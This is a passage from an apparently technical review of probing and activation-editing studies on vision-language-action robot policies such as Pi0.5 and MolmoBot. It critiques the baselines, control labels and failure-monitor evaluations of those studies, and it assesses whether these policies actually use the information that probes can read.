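Task identity explains almost none of the success scores in LIBERO-Goal, as the last section mentioned, but scene identity can matter a lot. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a probe for the direction from MolmoBot's gripper to the target object. Always predicting the average direction in the training data gives an error of 33.1 degrees. Predicting the true average direction of each scene gives 19.0 degrees, and the probe's median error is 11.7 degrees. So recognising the scene could account for up to two thirds of the probe's improvement over the training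 average.

Arm pose seems to be a weaker alternative explanation for probes trained on success labels. In the LIBERO-Goal data of Zhang and colleagues, a probe on the joint readings has an R-squared of 0.20 on held-out demonstrations and 0.11 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.74 and 0.55 for a probe on Pi0.5. In a direct test on MolmoBot, the gripper's position predicted nothing about its distance from the target among states in which the two were less than 15 cm apart, so a probe that predicts these short distances cannot just be reading arm pose.

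Baselines should be more flexible than the probe, because a linear baseline that uses only one variable makes the probe look better than it is. A linear probe on the gripper's opening can't single out the half-closed position at which the fingers hold a mug, because that position lies between open and fully closed, but a lookup table can. Baselines should also combine variables. The gripper lookup for phase described earlier would do much better if it also used the step number.

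### How much does the robot policy add?

On held-out tasks, the success probes of Zhang and colleagues reach an R-squared of 0.39 on a random projection, 0.51 on DINOv2 and 0.55 on Pi0.5. The 0.39 reflects differences between frames that remain after the numbers are mixed arbitrarily. DINOv2, which had no robot training, achieves about three quarters of Pi0.5's improvement over the random projection. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, also reaches 0.51.

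Selection may explain part of the remaining 0.04 margin. The comparison reports the best feature from each family of networks, and Pi0.5 has several layers to choose from. LIBERO-Goal also has only ten tasks, so a different choice of held-out tasks could easily move the scores by more than 0.04.

Pi0.5's best feature, which produced the 0.55, was its vision encoder. This encoder processes the images before the language model combines them with the instruction. OpenVLA's best feature on held-out tasks was also its vision backbone, which contains a version of DINOv2. The highest scores therefore come from the parts of these policies that most resemble an ordinary vision network.

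Success is decodable from Pi0.5 regardless of how well a probe on DINOv2 does. But the results give little reason to think that this information came from learning to control a robot. A simpler explanation is that the images show how close a task is to completion, and any good vision network makes this available to a linear probe. Someone who only wants a monitor might do nearly as well with DINOv2, and could use it with any policy.

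A failure monitor also performed about as well on general image features as on a policy's activations. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran FAIL-Detect, which flags unusual inputs, once on features from a DINO network and once on Pi0.5's activations. The AUROC for whole episodes was 0.881 on the image features and 0.904 on the activations. With 300 successes and 300 failures, each figure has a standard error of about 0.013, so the difference could be due to chance. On unseen tasks, the image features scored slightly higher, at 0.667 against 0.634.

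Comparing a network with its own earlier version gives better evidence that robot training has an effect. In the paper on decoding progress, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on PaliGemma, on Pi0.5 before and after fine-tuning, and on a fine-tuned Pi0. The probes could read progress from all four, but they did substantially better on the three robot policies than on PaliGemma, with similar results across the three. This suggests that large-scale robot training, not fine-tuning, makes progress easier to read. However, the robot policies also receive joint readings, which PaliGemma does not, so arm pose could explain some of the gap.

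That result also casts doubt on an explanation by Zhang and colleagues. In their data, Pi0 scores 0.07 on held-out tasks, far below the random projection, and they suggest that its representation has specialised in producing actions. But Pi0 did as well as Pi0.5 when probed for progress. The labels and benchmarks differ, so both results could be correct, but an error in extracting the Pi0 features seems at least as likely.

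A probe can also rely on the image when the label depends on the instruction. Bhardwaj and colleagues took demonstrations such as putting a pear on a plate and changed the noun in the instruction to "apple", but kept the images the same. A robot that carries the pear makes no progress towards plating the apple, yet the output of the probe with the R-squared of 0.95 hardly changed. This probe's input is the average of all tokens entering the language model, including hundreds of image patches, so changing one noun barely affects it. The researchers then trained another probe at layer 10, with swapped instructions labelled as no progress. It responded to the noun, but its R-squared on ordinary demonstrations was only 0.33.

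### Comparing frames from the same task and step

The matched comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which rules out task identity and elapsed time together, works as follows:

1. Group all frames by task and time step.
2. Within each group, form pairs whose labels differ by at least 0.20.
3. Count a pair as correct if the probe gives the higher score to the frame with the higher label. A tie counts as half.
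4. Report the share of correct pairs.

Here are three invented episodes of one task at step 60, with labels from the discounted success rule:

| Episode | Label at step 60 | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| A: succeeds after 80 steps | 0.83 | 0.4 |
| B: succeeds after 120 steps | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| C: fails | 0 | 0.1 |

All three pairs differ by at least 0.20. The probe orders A and C correctly, as well as B and C, but it puts B above A, so it scores 67%. A clock or a baseline that used only the task's name would give all three frames the same score and get 50% from the ties.

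The main Pi0.5 probe was right on 94.22% of 4,605 pairs. This is strong evidence that it reads something other than task and time, although 94.22% is the highest of ten runs, which averaged 92.16% and went as low as 89.58%. All the pairs come from three tasks, and the probe did about equally well on each: opening a middle drawer, pushing a plate and placing a bottle on a wine rack.

Zhang and colleagues also report a shuffled control, in which they randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as the positive one. Accuracy fell to 50.05%, and they cite this as further evidence against shortcuts. But the swap gives 50% for any probe. If a probe is right on a share a of the pairs, its expected accuracy after the swap is

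½a + ½(1 − a) = ½

This is true of a probe that reads success, a probe that reads only the gripper, and even the correct labels. The 50.05% confirms that the random swap worked, but it does not rule out any shortcut. All of the evidence against task and time as explanations comes from the matching.

The shuffle by whole episodes described earlier would be more informative, because it could expose a probe that memorises episodes. Memorisation is possible here because Pi0.5's language model has 2,048 numbers per token and the dataset has 1,400 trajectories, so a linear probe has enough weights to store much of what distinguishes one trajectory from another. The paper describes applying a trained probe to a table of features, but does not state whether the pairs came only from held-out trajectories. If they include training episodes, the 94.22% is probably too high. Forming the pairs from the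 test trajectories alone would settle this without new robot runs.

Even with held-out pairs, a high score could still reflect arm pose, gripper state or general image content. At step 60, a robot that has just missed the drawer handle looks different from one that is pulling the drawer open, and DINOv2 features might separate the two just as well as Pi0.5's. Zhang and colleagues report pair accuracy only for Pi0.5, so the next step would be to run the same test on DINOv2 features and joint readings. The pairs also mix two kinds of comparison, because some compare a success with a failure and others, like A and B, compare a fast success with a slow one.

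Matching within a task can't show whether scores are comparable between tasks, and another experiment in the paper suggests that they are not. Zhang and colleagues kept the image but swapped the instruction for another task's. The probe on the last vision-language layer scored the original instruction higher in only 53.7% of cases. For opening the top drawer, the correct instruction lowered the score by 1.40 on average, more than the label's whole range. For the wine rack, it raised the score by 1.24. The probe's output therefore depends strongly on the wording, in ways that have little to do with whether the robot is close to its goal.

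### Random labels as a control

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks for probes of language models. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever the word appears, so a probe can predict the labels in new sentences only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus its score on the random ones. If a probe scored 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, most of its success could be memorisation.

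This control works because the same words recur in the test data. Individual robot frames don't recur, so if each frame gets its own random label, the training labels carry no information about the test labels. Any probe then scores about 50% on test frames, however easily it memorises, and selectivity is just the real score minus about 50 points.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained small neural networks of increasing size on real and shuffled progress labels and found a large gap even for the largest. If the shuffle is frame by frame and the scores come from held-out frames, such a gap confirms only that progress is decodable. For the control to add anything, its labels have to behave like robot labels, which stay constant for many frames and change a few times per episode. There are at least three ways to construct them:

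- **By episode.** Every frame of an episode gets the same random label, as in the coin-toss example, so a high score means that the probe recognises episodes or near copies of them.
- **By segment.** Researchers divide the usual schedule of each task into, say, ten parts and give each part a random label, which is the same in every episode of that task. These labels recur in test episodes, as Hewitt and Liang's words do. A high score means that the probe can attach an arbitrary label to any stage of any task.
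- **By shifting in time.** Researchers move the real labels of each episode by a random number of steps and wrap them around the end. If the robot holds the bowl in frames 59 to 108 of 120, a shift of 40 puts the label on frames 99 to 120 and 1 to 28. The label keeps its length but loses its link to the grasp.

Giving each frame an independent random label would also hide a leak, as shuffling labels frame by frame does. If a frame split puts 80% of frames in the training set, copying the nearest training frame's label would be right 50% of the time on these labels, but about 95% of the time if the frames in each ten-frame segment shared one random label.

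However, a highly selective probe can still rely on a shortcut. Closed fingers predict "grasped" but not a random label, so a probe that read only the fingers would be highly selective. Control labels test how much a probe can memorise. To find out which real variable it responds to, researchers need data in which the variables don't always change together.

### Contact at the wrong moment

MolmoBot's contact probe is 91.3% accurate on natural episodes, but it could be detecting finger closure or the stage of the episode, because the gripper usually touches the object just as the fingers close, at about the same stage each time. In *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, the researchers separated contact from these cues by stopping 123 episodes, holding the arm still and teleporting the object in 1 cm steps along the line between it and the gripper.

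For an "early touch", they moved the object towards the gripper until the two touched, while the policy was still commanding an open gripper. For an "induced slip", they started with the gripper touching the object, usually in a closed grasp, and moved the object away until contact broke. They continued for three steps past each change and rendered new images from both cameras after every step. The probe had been trained only on natural episodes from other houses.

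The probe still decoded contact well above chance in both tests. The paper plots these scores, and those of two baselines on natural episodes (a timer and the gripper's closure), but doesn't state them in the text, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction. Elapsed time cannot explain the result, because the arm stood still and contact changed at a moment when it normally would not.

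To test whether the probe was reading the gripper instead of contact, the researchers repeated the early touches with the fingers forced shut, and detection did not get worse. They also repeated the slips with the fingers forced open, but this usually releases the object, so only 24 poses were usable. The probe gave contact the higher score at 18 of the 24 (75%). If the poses were independent, random scoring would do at least this well about 1% of the time. The researchers consider 24 poses too few to compare with the ordinary slips.

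The tests don't rule out that the probe detects nearness rather than contact. When an object approaches in 1 cm steps, it is closest in the frames with contact, so a distance probe would also rank those frames correctly. The researchers checked the reverse possibility, that their short-range distance probe was detecting contact, and found nearly the same error on states in which the object touched only its supporting surface (1.46 cm, compared with 1.45 cm). Separating contact from nearness would require frames with nearly the same distance but different contact, such as a finger resting against a mug and a finger 2 mm away from it.

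A high probe score could also reflect general image content. A probe can read contact from the wrist camera's image patches at the first layer of the vision-language part, when that network has done almost no processing. Contact becomes about as readable from the fixed camera's patches and the text tokens only in the middle layers. A probe on DINOv2 features of the wrist image would show whether contact can be read without a robot policy.

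### Showing the policy the same frame twice

MolmoBot's phase probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.92 on natural episodes, but it did less well when the researchers changed the policy's input. MolmoBot can normally detect motion by comparing the current frame with the one from eight steps earlier. The researchers picked 797 moments from 122 episodes and queried the policy twice at each, once with the normal frames and once with the current frame in both places, so that nothing appeared to be moving.

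The true phase was the same in both queries, but when the arm was reaching, the repeated frame shifted the decoded phase towards "grasp". During grasp, transport and place, the decoded phase mostly stayed the same. The vision-language part showed the same shift as the action expert.

The researchers conclude that the policy infers phase from motion. MolmoBot does not receive its previous actions, so it has to infer the phase again each time it plans. They suggest that in demonstrations the arm stops moving while the gripper closes or opens, and that the policy has learned to treat a still arm as a sign that the phase is changing.

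The planned gripper command is another possible explanation. The repeated frame increased the share of planned steps with a closed gripper by 43 percentage points during reach, reduced it by 68 points during place, and didn't change it during transport. A probe that read only the planned command would therefore also switch from "reach" to "grasp", stay on "transport", and stay on "place" as the fingers opened. The same problem applies to the vision-language part, where a probe can read the gripper command with an R-squared of 0.86 by layer 20. The experiment shows that motion affects the decoded phase, but not whether it does so through an estimate of phase or through the next command.

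Either way, the probe's score of 0.92 does not apply once the robot has stopped. The probe may classify a robot that freezes on its way to a bowl as grasping. This is a serious weakness in a monitor, because such a freeze is one of the failures an operator most wants to catch.

### Early warning or clock?

Elapsed time is an especially strong alternative explanation for a high probe score when the label depends on when an episode ended. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested whether OpenVLA's activations predict failure. They ran the policy on five LIBERO-10 tasks, 20 times each, first with normal images and then with a black rectangle covering part of the view. The rectangle reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%.

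In each failed episode, a logger recorded the first wrong grasp, drop or stall as the moment of failure. If it detected none of these, it recorded the time limit. Steps counted as positive if they fell at that moment or in the 15 steps before it. A linear probe on layer 16 separated these steps from the others in failed episodes with an AUROC of 0.972 and a precision-recall area of 0.352. A baseline that measured how much the planned actions changed when the image moved slightly had an AUROC of 0.496.

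Every step in this comparison comes from a failed episode, so differences in length between successes and failures cannot help the probe. But a clock can still do very well. Suppose that failed episodes last 500 steps and that the logger records the failure at the time limit. The positives are then the last 16 steps, and the step number alone ranks them perfectly. A much cruder signal is enough to match the published scores:

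| What the score responds to | AUROC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| The exact step number | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only whether the step is among the last 45 | 0.970 | 0.36 |
| Layer-16 probe, as reported | 0.972 | 0.352 |

The assumption of 500 steps is realistic. A monitor that barely beats chance should have a precision-recall area close to the share of positives. The weakest monitor in the study scores 0.035, and 16 steps out of 500 is 3.2%. There is also some evidence that the logger recorded failures late. In related runs, where an alarm made the robot pause or repeat its last action, some monitors warned more than 400 steps before the recorded failure on average. Mahato and Ren do not report how many failures they logged at the time limit or include a clock baseline, but they acknowledge that the probe may read task progress.

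The training procedure could also produce such a crude signal. The positives were the last 20 steps before a failure, and the negatives from failed episodes were steps more than 60 before it. Training left out the steps in between, so the probe was not trained to separate them from the positives.

OpenVLA processes one image at a time, but its activations could still reflect the step number through the rectangle. The rectangle's placement was a fixed function of the random seed, the task, the episode and the time step, and the runs used for training and testing shared all of these. If the rectangle moved from step to step, its position could indicate the time step. Training and test episodes also began from identical states, so many were probably near copies of each other. Mahato and Ren state that their results do not show prediction on independent episodes.

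Testing the probe on a different disturbance gives a better idea of what carries over. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689 and its precision-recall area to 0.062, about twice the share of positives. A simpler monitor, which used only the difference between the average activations of failed and successful episodes, had a smaller drop in AUROC, from 0.654 to 0.635. So the probe lost most of its advantage over the simpler monitor when image shifts replaced the rectangle. Even the 0.689 may partly reflect elapsed time, since the tasks, starting states and seed were still the same.

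With a third disturbance, a change of colours, the policy had no failures in 100 episodes, so those episodes could not test the probe. This is odd, because the policy failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images. Unless the colour change helped the policy, something else differed between the runs, and it would be worth finding out what before relying on the other comparisons.

Mahato and Ren saved the activations and failure times for every step, so they could test, without running the robot again, whether elapsed time explains the probe's score. They could measure how well the step number alone predicts failure, using the same metric as for the probe. They could then compare the probe's output at each step before a failure with its output at the same step of another episode of that task in which no failure was near. If the probe still ranked those pairs correctly in episodes from starting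 states it had not trained on, elapsed time would not explain its score.

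## Does the policy use what the probe reads?

A probe can have accurate labels, a strict data split and a control for every rival explanation, and still read something that has no effect on the robot's movements. Those checks test how the activations relate to the world. Claim 4 is about how the activations affect the robot's actions, so testing it requires changing something and measuring what the robot does.

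A probe can read a quantity that the policy doesn't use. In a simplified policy, suppose the robot's command is u · z, where z is the activation vector and u is a fixed vector of weights, and a probe computes w · z. Adding αw to the activations changes the probe's output by α‖w‖² and the command by α(u · w). If u and w are perpendicular, the command doesn't change.

Training can easily produce a policy that keeps the target object's name in its activations without using it. If the demonstrations always pair each scene with the same target object, a policy can get every training action right by inferring the target from the scene, and nothing in the training penalises it for ignoring the name.

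### Changing the instruction in a fixed scene

In the fixed-scene experiment mentioned at the start, Jiang and colleagues tested for this in LIBERO-Object and in six real scenes. They changed one name in the instruction, for example replacing "ketchup" with "milk" in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". Two of the four policies, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world-action models, which also learn to predict future images.

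| Policy | Headed for requested object | Completed requested task | Headed for original object | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5, simulated | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Pi0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
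| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The robots mostly carried out the wrong task competently, so poor motor control can't explain the result.

Jiang and colleagues then trained linear probes on Pi0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to predict the requested object and the scene. They used 60 combinations of scene and instruction from LIBERO-Object and 36 from the real robot. Accuracy on held-out combinations was essentially perfect for the object and nearly perfect for the scene, before and after fine-tuning.

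The result for the object is not very surprising, because the instructions follow one template and differ only in the object's name, and the probes read the average of the instruction tokens. A probe on the raw word vectors, before the policy had processed them, would probably do just as well. The result shows that the network preserves the name, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show the policy has located the named object in the image. The result for the scene is more informative. All six real scenes share the same six instructions, so the words give no clue to the scene, and information about it must have reached the instruction tokens from the images.

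The instruction does affect these policies in other tests. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the object names with random nouns, Pi0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Object fell only from 98.2% to 96.6%. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered it to 64.9%. On LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one layout, a random sentence lowered the success rate from 98.0% to 11.7%. So the policy depends heavily on the instruction when the scene doesn't determine the task. A claim that a policy "uses" the instruction therefore has to specify the situations, as a claim about decodability has to specify the data.

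Measuring attention is a weaker way to test whether a policy uses information. Jiang and colleagues estimated that instruction tokens supply about 26% to 28% of the input to Pi0.5's action expert on LIBERO, but only 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. Yet a random sentence still lowered Pi0.5's success rate on RoboTwin's standard scenes from 72.8% to 48.9%, so a small share of attention does not imply a small effect.

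### When a test finds no effect

Grant and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with five VLAs. Linear probes could easily decode the instruction from the activations, but in four of the five models, the instruction influenced behavior less than the images did whenever the scene made the task clear.

In one of their experiments, deleting the instruction cut Pi0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Object from 92% to 22%, although random nouns had hardly mattered in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. The simpler explanation for the difference is that an empty instruction is unlike anything in the training data, but the two groups may also have used different versions of Pi0.5. A large drop after deleting an input shows that the policy needs something in that position, but not that it uses the object's name.

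Grant and colleagues then took activations from runs with the correct instruction and inserted them into the vision-language part during runs with an empty instruction. Each success rate comes from 50 episodes.

| Suite | Normal instruction | Empty instruction | Empty, with inserted activations | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 90% | 6% | 80% | 88% |
| LIBERO-Object | 92% | 22% | 70% | 69% |
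| LIBERO-Spatial | 88% | 62% | 78% | 62% |

The insertion recovered an estimated 16 percentage points on LIBERO-Spatial, which is not statistically significant (95% interval about −2 to 34, p = 0.13). The empty instruction had caused a 26-point drop, so the data are compatible with both no recovery and full recovery. There was less to recover on this suite, and 50 episodes were too few to measure the recovery precisely.

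The same caution applies to tests of whether an object's name changes where a robot reaches. Suppose researchers run a policy 20 times with each of ten names in a fixed scene and record where the gripper closes. An analysis of variance compares the differences between names with the scatter within each name. A p-value of 0.25 would mean differences at least as large as those observed arise a quarter of the time when names have no effect. But if one of the ten names shifted the reach by half a standard deviation, the test would fail to detect the shift about three times in four.

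A confidence interval for the shift towards the named object is more useful. If the objects stand 15 cm apart and the interval runs from −1 cm to 2 cm, the arm is not following the name, even if a small effect remains possible. Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by counting how often the robot heads for each object. They base their conclusion on large observed percentages, not on the absence of a significant difference.

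### Editing the activations

A changed instruction affects many activations at once, so it can't test whether one particular variable matters. For that, researchers add a vector to the activations while the policy runs and measure how its commands change. (The contact and phase tests on MolmoBot changed the scene or the images, so they tested what the probes respond to, not what the policy uses.)

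The wrist experiment in *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* shows why the direction of the response needs careful interpretation. The researchers edited activations at layer 9 of the action expert to encode a wrist angle 20 or 40 degrees above or below the true one. The planned movement turned the wrist in the opposite direction from the edit, by 0.33 degrees for each degree of edited offset, with a spread of 0.08.

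This is what one would expect if the activations encode the current angle, and the policy turns the wrist by some fraction k of the remaining distance to its goal:

command = k × (goal angle − encoded angle)

Suppose the wrist is at 30 degrees and the goal is 50. Adding 20 degrees to the encoded angle makes it 50, and the command drops to zero. In general, adding Δ degrees changes the command by −kΔ, where the measured k is about a third. If the edit is applied at every step, the wrist should keep turning until it is Δ degrees short of the goal. In 32-step rollouts, it turned by 1.0 to 1.3 times the added angle, in the opposite direction.

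The policy therefore uses the encoded angle, although someone who expected the wrist to follow the edit would have called the experiment a failure. The paper calls this a "belief" edit, as opposed to an "action" edit, which changes the command directly. Reversing the direction of the edit reversed the response, so a general disturbance of the network is an unlikely explanation.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi et al., 2026) treats reading and steering as separate problems for this reason. It defines a vector v as steering a physical quantity if increasing α in z + αv never lowers the quantity's expected value after the robot acts. The vector may need to differ between states, because the same change in a command can have different physical effects. In the wrist experiment, the edit that raises the encoded angle lowers the real angle.

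#### Readable but no longer effective

The gripper results on MolmoBot's vision-language part are the clearest case of information that stays readable after it stops affecting the policy's output. A probe reads the commanded gripper opening with an R-squared of 0.86 by layer 20, and the command remains readable in later layers. The researchers used gradients from the policy's output to search for edits that would reverse the command, from open to closed or vice versa. Edits in early layers reversed it, but by layer 28, edits did so no more often than a control edit.

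MolmoBot's structure may explain this result. Its two networks are connected layer by layer, so an edit at layer 28 can reach only about the last fifth of the action expert, which by then has probably computed the command from what it read earlier. The finding therefore shows only that the copy of the gripper information in the late layers has little influence, not that the policy ignores gripper information in its vision-language part. The rates are also imprecise because only 29 edits were scored per layer. Three reversals out of 29, for example, would be compatible with a true rate from 2% to 27%.

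A failed edit is stronger evidence when researchers have searched for one that works, as they did here. Simply adding the probe's direction is a weaker test. The paper gives an example in which the activations trace a helix as a quantity t changes:

φ(t) = (t, cos t, sin t)

A linear probe can read t perfectly from the first coordinate. But adding 1 to that coordinate alone produces a combination of values that never occurs naturally. If the policy reads t from the second and third coordinates, the edit has no effect, even though the policy uses t.

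Linear edits work for some variables. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues) reports that linear probes recover action-related features accurately from Pi0.5 but poorly from OpenVLA, and that small linear edits reliably steer Pi0.5 while it continues to control the robot. Grant and colleagues say these edits changed the grasp and the chosen object on a real robot. The progress probe from earlier sections also reads Pi0.5 well, but it provides no meaningful way to steer the policy. How accurately a probe reads a policy is therefore not enough to predict whether an edit will work.

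The poor result for OpenVLA doesn't contradict the accuracies above 0.90 that Lu and colleagues found for the same model, because their labels described objects and relations that hardly changed within a task. Poor linear readability also doesn't show that OpenVLA lacks these features, because it could use them in a nonlinear form.

### Edits need held-out data and controls

Like a probe, an edit can appear to work because it was tested on the data used to fit it. The MolmoBot study optimised each gripper edit on the same state used to test it, so a reversed command shows only that some edit works in that state. With enough dimensions, a gradient search may find an edit that works but has nothing to do with how the policy normally controls the gripper.

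Comparing the edits with natural activations helps to rule this out. At layer 32 of the action expert, the edits point from the cluster of natural "open" activations towards the "closed" cluster, and vice versa. At layer 9, they still reverse the command but don't point from one cluster to the other. The evidence that the policy ordinarily uses the edited direction is therefore much stronger at layer 32.

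The wrist edit had a stricter test, because the researchers trained the network that produces the edit without the test scenes. Their 28 conditions come from seven scenes with four edits each, so the effective sample size is closer to seven. They also excluded an eighth scene, in which the wrist rotated strongly without any edit.

Editing activations along a random direction is a common but weak control. In 768 dimensions, the size of MolmoBot's action-expert activations, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any given direction. A random edit therefore changes the probe's output by only about 4% as much as an edit of the same length along the probe's direction. Stricter controls use the direction of a probe trained on an unrelated label or on labels shuffled between episodes. These control edits should be the same length as the real edit.

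Researchers should also measure an edit's side effects. In Pi0.5 and MolmoAct2, an edit along a single direction reversed the gripper command in 94% to 96% of attempts on DROID data, but it disturbed the arm's commands 2.4 to 4.3 times as much as the best unrestricted edit. These commands were decoded but not executed, so the effect on a moving robot is unknown.

An intervention can also be uninformative because it replaces too much of the network. Grant and colleagues recorded Pi0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. The robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. They conclude that the activations encode a movement tied to fixed coordinates, but they overwrote all the action tokens at layers 16 and 17 of the 18-layer action expert. Almost no computation remains after that point, so the policy would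 replay the old movement largely regardless of what earlier layers represent.

### Choosing actions with a probe's score

Zhang and colleagues tested their success probe on behaviour without editing any activations. They used its score to choose between actions that Pi0.5 proposed:

1. Sample 16 chunks of actions from Pi0.5 and keep the first five actions of each.
2. Save the simulator's state, then try out each of the 16 options from that state.
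3. For each option, record whether the task succeeded, how much reward the simulator gave, and how the probe scores the resulting observation.
4. If any option succeeded, choose the successful one with the highest probe score. Otherwise, choose the option with the highest sum of normalised reward and normalised probe score.
5. Restore the simulator and carry out the chosen actions.

They compared this with carrying out Pi0.5's ordinary output and with choosing one of the 16 options at random.

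| Task | Episodes per method | Ordinary output | Random choice | Guided choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the plate | 300 | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Put the bottle on the wine rack | 300 | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 150 | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

For the plate, the total gain is 17.6 points, from 26.7% to 44.3%. Random choice accounts for 7 of those points, perhaps because the robot replans after every five actions. The other 10.6 come from the simulated success check, the reward and the probe together.

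The success check alone could greatly raise the success rate. Suppose the plate is nearly in place and each option has an independent 10% chance of finishing the task. A random choice succeeds 10% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 16 options succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. The selector finds a successful option by trying them all. The probe then only chooses between options that have already succeeded, so it can't affect whether the task succeeds.

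The probe can affect which option is chosen only when none succeeds within five actions. If the simulator gives reward only for success, all the options then have the same reward, and the probe alone determines the choice. It might then contribute a good deal by steering the robot towards states from which success is more likely. But no experiment in the paper or its appendix removes the probe while keeping the success check and the reward, so the probe's share of the gain is unknown.

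The appendix reports experiments that vary the number of options and the randomness of the sampling. It also reports results for a "student" model trained to imitate the selector's choices without running simulations. On the top drawer, the student succeeded in 43 of 50 episodes, compared with 35 for random choice. On the middle drawer, it succeeded in 23, compared with 25 for random choice. These results don't isolate the probe's effect either, because the student learned from choices that also depended on simulated success and reward.

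Researchers could run the missing comparison by keeping the selector and replacing the probe's score with a random number. A second version could use a probe on DINOv2 features to test whether the score requires a robot policy. The method is slow, taking about eight minutes per plate episode compared with 22 seconds for Pi0.5's ordinary output, but these runs would take no longer than the original ones.

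Even a clear gain from the probe would not establish claim 4. The selector is a separate program that ranks the actions Pi0.5 proposes, and Pi0.5 never receives the score. If the ranking helps, the activations contain useful information that Pi0.5 did not fully use when it proposed the actions.

### A monitor only has to predict

For failure detection, it arguably doesn't matter whether the policy uses the information the probe reads, because a monitor only has to predict the failure. Information the policy doesn't use may even be the most valuable, since a policy that already acted on signs of failure might have corrected the mistake.

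A monitor has to predict which object the robot will reach for. In the fixed-scene tests, a display of the decoded target would have shown the requested object almost every time, while Pi0.5 usually headed for the original one. An operator relying on the display would usually have expected the wrong object. To catch this failure, a monitor needs a second probe, trained on the object the robot reaches for, and an alarm for when the two probes' predictions differ. Its test data must include many episodes in which the requested and reached objects differ.

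Claim 4 is needed again when an operator wants to correct the robot by editing its activations, rather than only stop it or take over.
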